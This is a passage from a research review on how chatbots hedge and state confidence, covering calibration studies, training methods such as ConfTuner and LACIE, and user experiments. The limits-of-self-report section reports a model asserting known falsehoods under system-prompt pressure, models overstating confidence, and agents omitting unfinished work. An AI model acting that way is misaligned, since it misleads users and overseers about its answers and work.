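Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. Then they calculated the internal confidence that each model attached to each phrase on each set of questions:

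confidence of a phrase = (1/*S*) × Σ conf(*s*)

*S* is the number of sentences in which the model used the phrase, and conf(*s*) is its internal confidence in sentence *s*, estimated from how often repeated answers contradicted that sentence. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences and its confidence in them was 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the phrase would get 0.7. Liu and Cohan counted only phrases that a model had used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate phrase.

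They then checked how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences. The table shows six of the models. The spread in the last column is the standard deviation of a model's phrases on one set of questions, divided by their average.

| Model | Average error, same question set | Average error, different question set | Spread between phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.16 |
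| GPT-5 Mini | 11 points | 19 points | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.29 |

Within one set of questions, a phrase meant roughly the same thing each time. Predictions based on those meanings were worse on a different set for every model, and for GPT-5 the error more than doubled. This was partly because phrases stood for more confidence on question sets that were easier for the model. Someone who learns from film trivia what "probably" means in a chatbot's answers could therefore be badly wrong about what it means in answers about drug doses.

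The phrases also covered a narrow range of confidence. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases averaged 80% confidence, a spread of 0.08 would mean that most of them stood for between about 74% and 86%. A reader who saw "possibly" in one place and "almost certainly" in another would imagine a big difference where there was hardly any. Larger models used their phrases more consistently than smaller ones, but tended to use them over a narrower range. Telling the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty narrowed the range further.

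Some of the bunching may occur because the models were confident on most questions, rather than because they chose phrases poorly. Liu and Cohan note that the models' internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 on every set of questions, so the models had some doubt to express. But that range doesn't show how often confidence was low. If a strong model answers nearly every question consistently, the average confidence for every phrase will be high, however carefully the model chooses its words.

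Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to another. The correlation between the rankings was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. So most of the consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences.

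This limitation matters less for lay users, because the safest design from the earlier section only requires a model to tell doubtful answers from the rest. The model says a clear "I'm not sure" when an answer is doubtful and states other answers plainly. We can't assume that every model makes this distinction, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was just 0.32 with the unhedged sentences included.

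### When "very likely" means "probably not"

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared phrases with accuracy, whereas Liu and Cohan compared them with internal confidence. They used psychology studies to compile a dictionary of 115 phrases and the probabilities that people attach to them. They then had models answer questions using such phrases, and fitted new numbers to the phrases to best predict which answers were right. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

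| Phrase | Probability according to people | Fitted probability for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "sure" | 83% | 84% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

According to these figures, GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely". Most readers would assume the opposite. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, for example, people relied on "It's very likely" more often than on "I think it's".

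The individual numbers are unreliable. The 0% for "likely" probably comes from a small number of answers and doesn't show that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word. The researchers fitted the numbers on 300 questions from each set, and an answer could contain several phrases, which makes it hard to know which phrase to associate with an error. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

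The broader and more reliable result is that the phrases distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set when Duan and colleagues interpreted them with the human dictionary. The exception was GPT-4o on school math problems, where the score was 41%, worse than guessing. Using the fitted numbers instead raised that to about 60%. Numbers fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others, scoring between 60% and 72%. Models seem to use these phrases in similar ways, which overlap with human usage but don't fully match it.

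Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, provide evidence that at least one recent model has learned what these phrases mean to people, which makes ignorance of their meaning a less likely reason for that model to misuse them. They gave nine models lists of simulated forecasts, such as 100 estimates of the chance of a flood, and asked each to summarize the list with one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for keeping its phrases in the right order, and its choices differed from the probabilities that experts assign to the phrases by only 8 points on average. The other models, most of them small, did much worse.

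GPT-5.4 can choose suitable words for a probability it is given. If it still hedges badly about its own answers, it probably fails to use its own confidence when choosing words, rather than lacking the vocabulary. The study didn't test this, because the forecasts came from outside the model.

The models also had to describe how uncertain each forecast was, using seven phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them kept to mild phrases like "somewhat certain", even when the researchers gave them the relevant numbers. The unusual task may partly explain the low scores. Even the least certain forecasts were fairly precise, with estimates typically within about 7 points of their average, so "somewhat certain" reasonably described many of them. The scoring also penalized models for not using all seven phrases,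 and a different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

### The limits of self-report

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that people should expect little from a model's hedges about its own answers. When someone asks a model how confident it is, the reply is just more text. The model has learned from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

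ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were far too high, but they helped identify the problems it could solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored better than it would have by stating the same confidence every time. The preceding argument therefore goes too far if it means that a model's stated confidence carries no information, but it does explain why a number can sound precise and still be far off. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

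A model's stated confidence can be wrong even when it faithfully reports the model's own assessment, because that assessment can be mistaken. Khaitan and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. The one problem to which it gave a 90% chance of success reduced to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

A model can also misreport what it knows or how confident it is. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which models explaining their reasoning stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. More recently, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely than they were to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low.

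System prompts are instructions from the business that runs a chatbot, and users normally don't see them. Anthropic's finding is about false claims rather than missing hedges, but leaving out "I'm not sure" is a smaller step than asserting a known falsehood. If a shop told its chatbot to sound confident about its products, the chatbot might well comply. The customer would see a statement without a hedge and couldn't tell whether the system prompt had suppressed one.

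Checks that don't depend on the model's stated confidence can catch some overconfident answers. For example, a company can sample twenty answers to the same question and add a hedge if they disagree. This misses errors that the model repeats in all twenty samples. Catching those requires an outside source, such as checking the answer about spironolactone against the drug's official label.

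## Can models be trained to hedge accurately?

Training models to hedge accurately has partly worked. Researchers have trained small models to use words that match their internal confidence much more closely, usually with little loss of accuracy, and much of the improvement carries over to new subjects. They have had less success in getting models to separate their right answers from their wrong ones, which matters more to a lay user. Most of the researchers also measured only the wording and didn't check whether people then accepted fewer wrong answers.

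### Telling a model to hedge

The simplest method is to instruct the model to hedge when it is uncertain. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked a range of models short, difficult factual questions with and without such an instruction. A small scoring model then estimated how confident each answer sounded. The instruction raised the discrimination of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, from 62% to 82% and cut its calibration error from 54 points to 20. It had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose discrimination went from 50% to 53% and whose calibration error stayed at 47 points.

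Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tried to find an instruction that works on any model. They had GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges. The table shows their effect on faithfulness on PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who directed a film. As before, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, and the maximum is 1. GPT-4o wrote all the prompts used for the last two columns.

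| Model | Simple instruction to hedge | Examples of hedges added | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the examples of hedges, and less from telling the model that it understands its own uncertainty. Even the best score, 0.75, means the wording was off by 25 points on average.

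The improvement held across 14 models and ten sets of questions, including math and science. Human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers to those produced by the simple instruction 83% of the time, but they didn't have to decide whether to rely on an answer.

However, Liu and Cohan found that prompts of this kind also make a model's phrases harder to tell apart by the internal confidence behind them.

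### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

A model can be fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples, to hedge without being told to. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe two early examples of this from 2022. Mielke and colleagues trained a separate predictor to estimate whether a chatbot's answer was right, then steered the chatbot toward a reply with a suitable hedge. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence alongside its answers to math questions.

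Lin and colleagues had to decide what confidence the model should have stated. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model should have said 60% or 80%. They therefore used the model's average accuracy on similar questions as the target. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize this method for treating all the questions in a group as equally hard.

Eikema and colleagues avoid the problem by using the model's consistency. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has four steps:

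1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Reword the answer with the phrase that people associate with that share, such as "very likely" for 80–90%, "possible" for 40–55% or "impossible" for 10% or less.
4. Fine-tune the model on the reworded answers, so that it learns to hedge this way after being asked only once.

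The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, because it teaches the model to report its doubt, not to be more accurate. Generating the examples took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on one high-end chip.

Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on PopQA questions. The faithfulness of the largest, OLMo 2 13B, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on new PopQA questions. Telling the original model to express uncertainty, without training it, raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points across the three sets.

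The answers are less helpful than the scores suggest. In the PopQA test, the trained OLMo 2 13B called 34% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. Someone who wanted a name could reasonably wonder why the model mentioned him. The wording is also misleading, because a model that gives ten different names in ten attempts lacks the answer, while "it is impossible that Elsley directed it" implies that the model has ruled him out. "I don't know" would be more accurate and much clearer.

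This is easy to fix, because the method works with other phrases. When Eikema and colleagues used a different list, faithfulness was slightly higher, at 0.80. A developer could replace every phrase below some confidence cutoff with "I'm not sure", which nearly everyone in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game took as a reason to look the answer up.

Other teams have used similar methods. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) trained models on answers hedged according to the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The resulting hedges were well calibrated, particularly in answers that made a single claim. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on hedged answers to only 200 questions. On a different set of questions, the model's discrimination rose from 50% to 73% and its calibration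 error fell from 44 points to 28. The set it had trained on is much harder, and on new questions from that set its discrimination rose only from 48% to 58%, while its calibration error barely moved from 78 points.

### Why a squared penalty makes honesty pay

Since a model can be consistently wrong, another approach is to penalize it based on its stated confidence and whether each answer was right. The penalty is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right.

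The Brier score from the previous section is such a formula. Suppose a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the model states confidence *q*. Its penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating its confidence honestly. The table shows the penalties for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

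| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome is essential. Without it, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.30 for claiming 100% confidence and 0.42 for accurately stating 70%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

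ConfTuner, developed by Li and colleagues, applies this penalty directly. The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to 100, which it picks by assigning a probability to each of the 101 options. ConfTuner calculates the penalty for every option, given whether the answer was right, and averages the penalties, weighted by those probabilities. Training then shifts probability toward the numbers with lower penalties. Over many questions, the model should learn to say 70% about the kind of answer that is right 70% of the time.

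Li and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On new questions from that set, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48 points to 4. The next table shows average results on four sets the models had not trained on, which cover trivia, grade-school math, questions that need implicit reasoning, and questions based on common misconceptions.

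| Model | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 points | 13 points | 57% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 points | 25 points | 60% | 68% |
| Ministral 8B | 38 points | 21 points | 52% | 65% |

Training on numerical confidence also improved how the models expressed uncertainty in words. When Li and colleagues told the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in its answer, it wrote things like "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken." GPT-4o then estimated how confident each answer sounded. Across all five sets of questions, the trained model had a calibration error of 15 points and discrimination of 68%, compared with 19 points and 62% for the untrained model.

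A company might not have to retrain its main model. Li and colleagues had the trained Llama estimate the confidence of answers written by GPT-4o. Its estimates had an average calibration error of 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o's own estimates. Discrimination was only slightly better, at 63% compared with 59%.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this to teach models to reason through problems, typically giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

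The Brier penalty can't replace that reward on its own, because a model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty from every answer's score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a model that honestly states *p* earns an average of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its chances honestly.

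Some formulas that reward honesty can also reward deliberately wrong answers. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, penalizes confident errors without limit. Suppose a model earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus this penalty. A model with a 50% chance of being right that honestly reported 50% confidence would average about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero.

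Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
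| Original model | 40% | 53 points | 54% |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 37 points | 50% |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 3 points | 69% |
| **Six other sets** | | | |
| Original model | 53% | 40 points | 54% |
| Reward for right answers only | 54% | 46 points | 50% |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 56% | 21 points | 68% |

The model rewarded only for right answers scored the same as a model that gives 100% confidence every time. The Brier penalty fixed most of this problem. Accuracy was about one point lower on HotpotQA and slightly higher on the other datasets.

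Training on math problems gave similar results, but the improvement carried over less well to other subjects. On those subjects, calibration error was 25 points, compared with 49 when training rewarded only right answers, and discrimination was 60%, compared with 52%. Adding a warm-up stage with 500 examples of how to reason about uncertainty improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on those subjects from 51% to 44%.

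The model trained on HotpotQA also wrote more than twice as much as the one rewarded only for right answers, because it reasoned about its doubts before giving a confidence. Skipping that step removed most of the extra text but raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 3 points to 9, still far below the other model's 37.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model is often still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects and sometimes assigns high confidence to several contradictory answers. Their method also expresses confidence as numbers, which a developer would still have to turn into hedges.

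### Rewarding a model for judging itself

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for matching a model's hedges to its internal confidence. First, the model learns to put a confidence score on each sentence it writes. Training rewards it for scores that match its internal confidence, and also for accuracy, calibration and following the format. A second model then rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with hedges that suit the reader.

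The "metacognitive feedback" is an extra twist on the training. The model also predicts what share of its confidence scores are close to the mark. If its answer is more faithful than its other attempts at the same question, training multiplies that part of the reward signal by

1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

For example, suppose three of an answer's four scores are close to correct, so the actual share is 0.75. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 0.75 and 1.75 if it predicted 0.25. Training therefore favors faithful answers and gives a modest bonus when the model accurately predicts how faithful its answer is.

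The researchers trained the models on 2,000 PopQA questions and compared the result with MetaFaith and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on ten sets of questions. They measured faithfulness with a refined version of the earlier score.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
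| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the twist (numbers) | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the twist (hedges) | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The new method did best by a wide margin, beating even much larger models that had only a MetaFaith prompt, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70. It also worked on math and science questions when models were trained only on factual ones. The modification mattered a great deal for Qwen and much less for Llama.

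The older methods did worse in the table than in their own papers. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, whereas Eikema and colleagues had found losses of no more than a few points on the models and questions they tested. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own when they rerun it, but the result is a reason for a company to test any of these methods on the model it plans to use.

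High faithfulness doesn't guarantee useful hedges. After training, Llama's internal confidence had an average Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better) when compared with whether its answers were right. Always stating 41%, the model's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.24. Llama's hedges accurately reflected its internal confidence, but that confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Qwen did better, scoring 0.19, compared with about 0.25 for a constant confidence level.

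Human raters preferred the new method's wording to that of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. This isn't surprising, given how often the older method's answers use the word "impossible". As with MetaFaith, the raters judged the wording, not whether it would stop them from accepting a wrong answer.

### Training against a listener

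All the methods described so far compare a model's stated confidence with a number. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) instead trains a model on how a listener reacts to its answers. One model answers a question several times, and a second model, playing the listener, accepts or rejects each answer according to how confident it sounds. An outcome is good if the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The method pairs good outcomes with bad ones and trains the first model to prefer the good ones.

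If the listener believes the model's false claim that the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne, training penalizes the plain statement. If the same claim began with "I'm not sure, but", the listener might reject it, and training would favor that version. Because the listener responds to the whole answer, the model can also learn from signals that aren't on any list of hedges, such as an authoritative tone or a lot of detail.

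Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3 on trivia questions. Training with the simulated listener made all three models better calibrated. The models also gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and declined to answer more often.

The researchers then tested the method on people, who accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The drop was larger than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw first-person hedges accepted about 22% fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw none. But Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and the tasks were very different. Some of the 47% drop may also come from the model saying "I don't know", which leaves the reader no answer to accept.

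Li and colleagues retrained LACIE on HotpotQA for comparison with ConfTuner and found a smaller benefit. The average calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 28 points to 24, and its discrimination rose from 59% to 62%. The comparison tested percentages, which LACIE wasn't mainly designed to improve.

Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to answers that contain many claims. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence. They then used reinforcement learning to reward text that helped a reader, usually simulated by another model, give well-calibrated answers to related questions. In automated and human evaluations, the trained model's answers were better calibrated than those of models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

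How well training against a simulated listener works depends on how closely the listener resembles the real audience. A listener that rejects every answer beginning with "I think" would teach the model to use the phrase as a strong warning, but more than 40% of the players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game relied on such answers. A listener that interprets hedges as Americans do could teach a model to give Japanese users warnings that are too weak.

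### What a company would still have to show

A company that trains a model to hedge should first show that people make better decisions with it. It could randomly assign users to the original model or the trained one, give both groups questions with known answers, let them look things up, and compare their final answers. This would measure the harm from doubting right answers as well as the benefit from rejecting wrong ones. Even the LACIE result covers only whether people accepted an answer, not whether those who rejected it found a better one.

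The company would also have to show that the hedges are selective enough to do more good than harm in an accurate model. Most of the test questions were hard, so there were plenty of errors to flag. A model that is right 95% of the time must be about 8.4 times as likely to put a first-person hedge on a wrong answer as on a right one, according to the break-even figures from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Damani and colleagues' model had a discrimination of 68% on unfamiliar subjects. If its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that hedged 10% of the right answers would hedge about 27% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. At that ratio, first-person hedges would do more good than harm only if the model were wrong more than about 14% of the time. Hedging just 2% of the right answers would raise the ratio to about 4, but would leave more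 than 90% of the errors unhedged.

Larger models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 82% with only an instruction to hedge, while nearly all the models that researchers trained with these methods had 13 billion parameters or fewer, making them far smaller than the leading commercial models. Researchers need to test the training methods on a current commercial model and report its discrimination on real customer questions, not only its calibration or faithfulness.

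Models would also have to keep hedging accurately in everyday use. Most of these tests used a single question and a fairly short answer, and Li and colleagues say it is still unclear how well their method extends to more complex conversations. A company should check whether the model still hedges after a long exchange, when a user insists on a straight answer, and when a system prompt calls for a confident tone. The company should repeat these checks after every update, since further training could undo the effect.

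Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Li and colleagues trained their model on 2,000 examples in four minutes, using four chips. A company that already fine-tunes its models could afford to try this if it were willing to sell a product that hedges more often.

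## Can a lay user act on a hedge in a long answer or a delegated task?

Most of the experiments so far used short answers to questions that participants could look up. But chatbots also write long reports and programs, and some work for hours as agents, searching the web, editing files and running commands. Hedges are harder to use on this kind of work. A single hedge on a long answer doesn't show which claim is doubtful, and a lay user who finds the claim may have no way to check it. Agents also often fail to mention what they left undone. No experiment seems to have tested whether a hedge in an agent's report helps lay users.

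### Which claim is doubtful?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a report on acne treatments and gets 40 claims, two of them wrong. If the report opens with "I'm not sure all of this is right", the hedge is accurate, but the user doesn't know which claims to check. If the user has time to check five and picks them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 24%.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, mentioned earlier, compared three levels of detail in showing a model's doubt. In the experiment, 192 people with no medical job each answered eight yes/no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which was wrong on half of the questions. There were four groups of 48. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, or an answer with its doubtful words shaded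 red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

(These figures come from the paper's text. Its table differs by a few points.)

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people shown no uncertainty information.

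The researchers deliberately left the model's uncertainty uncorrected, so better estimates might have helped more. The displays also looked so different from one another that the level of detail may not explain the results. Because every question was yes or no, participants never had to find a wrong claim in a long text, as the reader of the acne report would.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people that task in *U-Lens*, a paper named after their tool. The tool marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two long answers about a person, an event or a scientific topic before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for the other, which labeled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could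 make five checks per answer.

People took 22.3 minutes on average with U-Lens, compared with 28.8 with the simpler display. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75. They judged the checked text correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. So even when nearly all the text they checked contained an error and a relevant Wikipedia page was one click away, people got about a quarter of their verdicts wrong.

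Marking some claims can also draw attention away from the rest. One participant said of an unmarked sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The researchers also avoided answers that were nearly free of errors. In a report with two errors in 40 claims, a tool like this would probably raise more false alarms for each error it found than it did in the study.

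### What do people do after a warning?

Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study at Seoul National University in which six people answered trivia questions with help from a chatbot that gave a source for each answer. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. But in the 404-person experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges didn't significantly change how often people opened links. The pilot's participants weren't allowed to search elsewhere, so the source was their only way to check.

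Half of the sources supported the chatbot's answer and half were unrelated to it. Among people who opened the source, 58% accepted the answer if the source supported it and 16% if it didn't. But the hedge lowered acceptance only modestly overall, from 63% to 57% with a supporting source and from 60% to 50% with an unrelated one.

These figures are also a little odd, because they imply that people who never opened the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one. The study doesn't report how often people's final answers were right, so it provides some evidence that a hedge can prompt people to check but none that checking helped them answer correctly.

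*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured how often people opened sources and how accurately they then answered, in an experiment with 308 participants. Each participant saw four answers with links to three sources, and 189 people never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them, though those who checked may have been more careful to begin with. People who checked still usually gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

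Some of the wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Noticing the mistake about Brazil takes only rough division, so a lack of knowledge isn't the only reason people accept wrong answers.

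Asking the chatbot follow-up questions doesn't seem to help much either. In a preliminary study, the same researchers had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again after prompting it further, for example by asking how confident it was or why it might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, although many of those answers were already right.

Checking is harder still when the output is a program. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet that estimates her taxes can see whether it opens, but not whether one formula uses last year's rate. A hedge such as "I'm not sure I used this year's tax rate, which is in cell B4" lets her compare one number with the tax authority's website, but she wouldn't know what to check if the chatbot only said "I'm not sure this is right."

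### Leaving out the doubtful parts

If readers can't act on a warning, a company could remove the doubtful content instead. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this on 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Participants read short biographies written by ChatGPT in which, on average, 43% of the claims were false. For each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

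| Treatment of the biography | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 58% |
| Highlighted false claims | 66% | 37% |
| Highlighted true claims | 78% | 60% |
| Removed false claims | 86% | 59% |
| Made false claims vague | 90% | 56% |

The researchers made claims vague by replacing, for example, "moving to Paris in 1950" with "moving to another country in the 1950s". People judged significantly better when the false claims were missing or vague than when they were highlighted. The differences from the unchanged biography were not significant.

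The experiment gives removal an unrealistic advantage. Do and Geyer used labels from human fact-checkers, so they could alter all the claims labeled false and only those. A real system would delete some true claims and leave some false ones, and readers might then be less suspicious of what remained. People who read the versions with missing or vague claims rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for the unchanged version. That extra trust was justified here, but it would be dangerous if the system had missed an important error.

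Removing a doubtful claim also can't help when it is the one the user asked about. If a user asks whether the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne and the chatbot is unsure, leaving out the claim leaves no answer. The chatbot could say that doctors sometimes prescribe the drug for acne, which is true and might be all some users need, but this vaguer reply could also hide that the chatbot didn't know whether the FDA had approved it.

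### Asking a question first

A chatbot's uncertainty is sometimes about what the user wants rather than what is true. A clarifying question can resolve this uncertainty, while a hedge only expresses it. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people examined an answer less carefully after the chatbot had asked them questions.

The study's 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then got one good plan and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan allowed two weeks for a lock that had to be in place within one week. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could spot the mistakes without expertise or research.

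People who had answered questions reviewed the plans for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52% of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the good plans (76% compared with 61%), so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general, perhaps partly because the plans suited their preferences better.

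The questions misled people most about the topics they covered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a plan with a mistake about something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. If the assistant asks whether someone wants to install the lock herself, she may assume that it has also accounted for the installation deadline. Clarifying questions still help the assistant find out what people want, but they don't replace a warning that the answer may be wrong.

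### Small risks add up

Suppose an agent plans a trip in twenty steps, such as checking visa rules, comparing flights and booking hotels. If each step is 97% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

An agent that considers each step separately could miss this risk. Each step's 3% chance of error is below the 5% threshold for checking the ink cartridge in the earlier example, so no single step would need a hedge. Yet the whole trip has a 46% chance of including a mistake. To bring that down to 5%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

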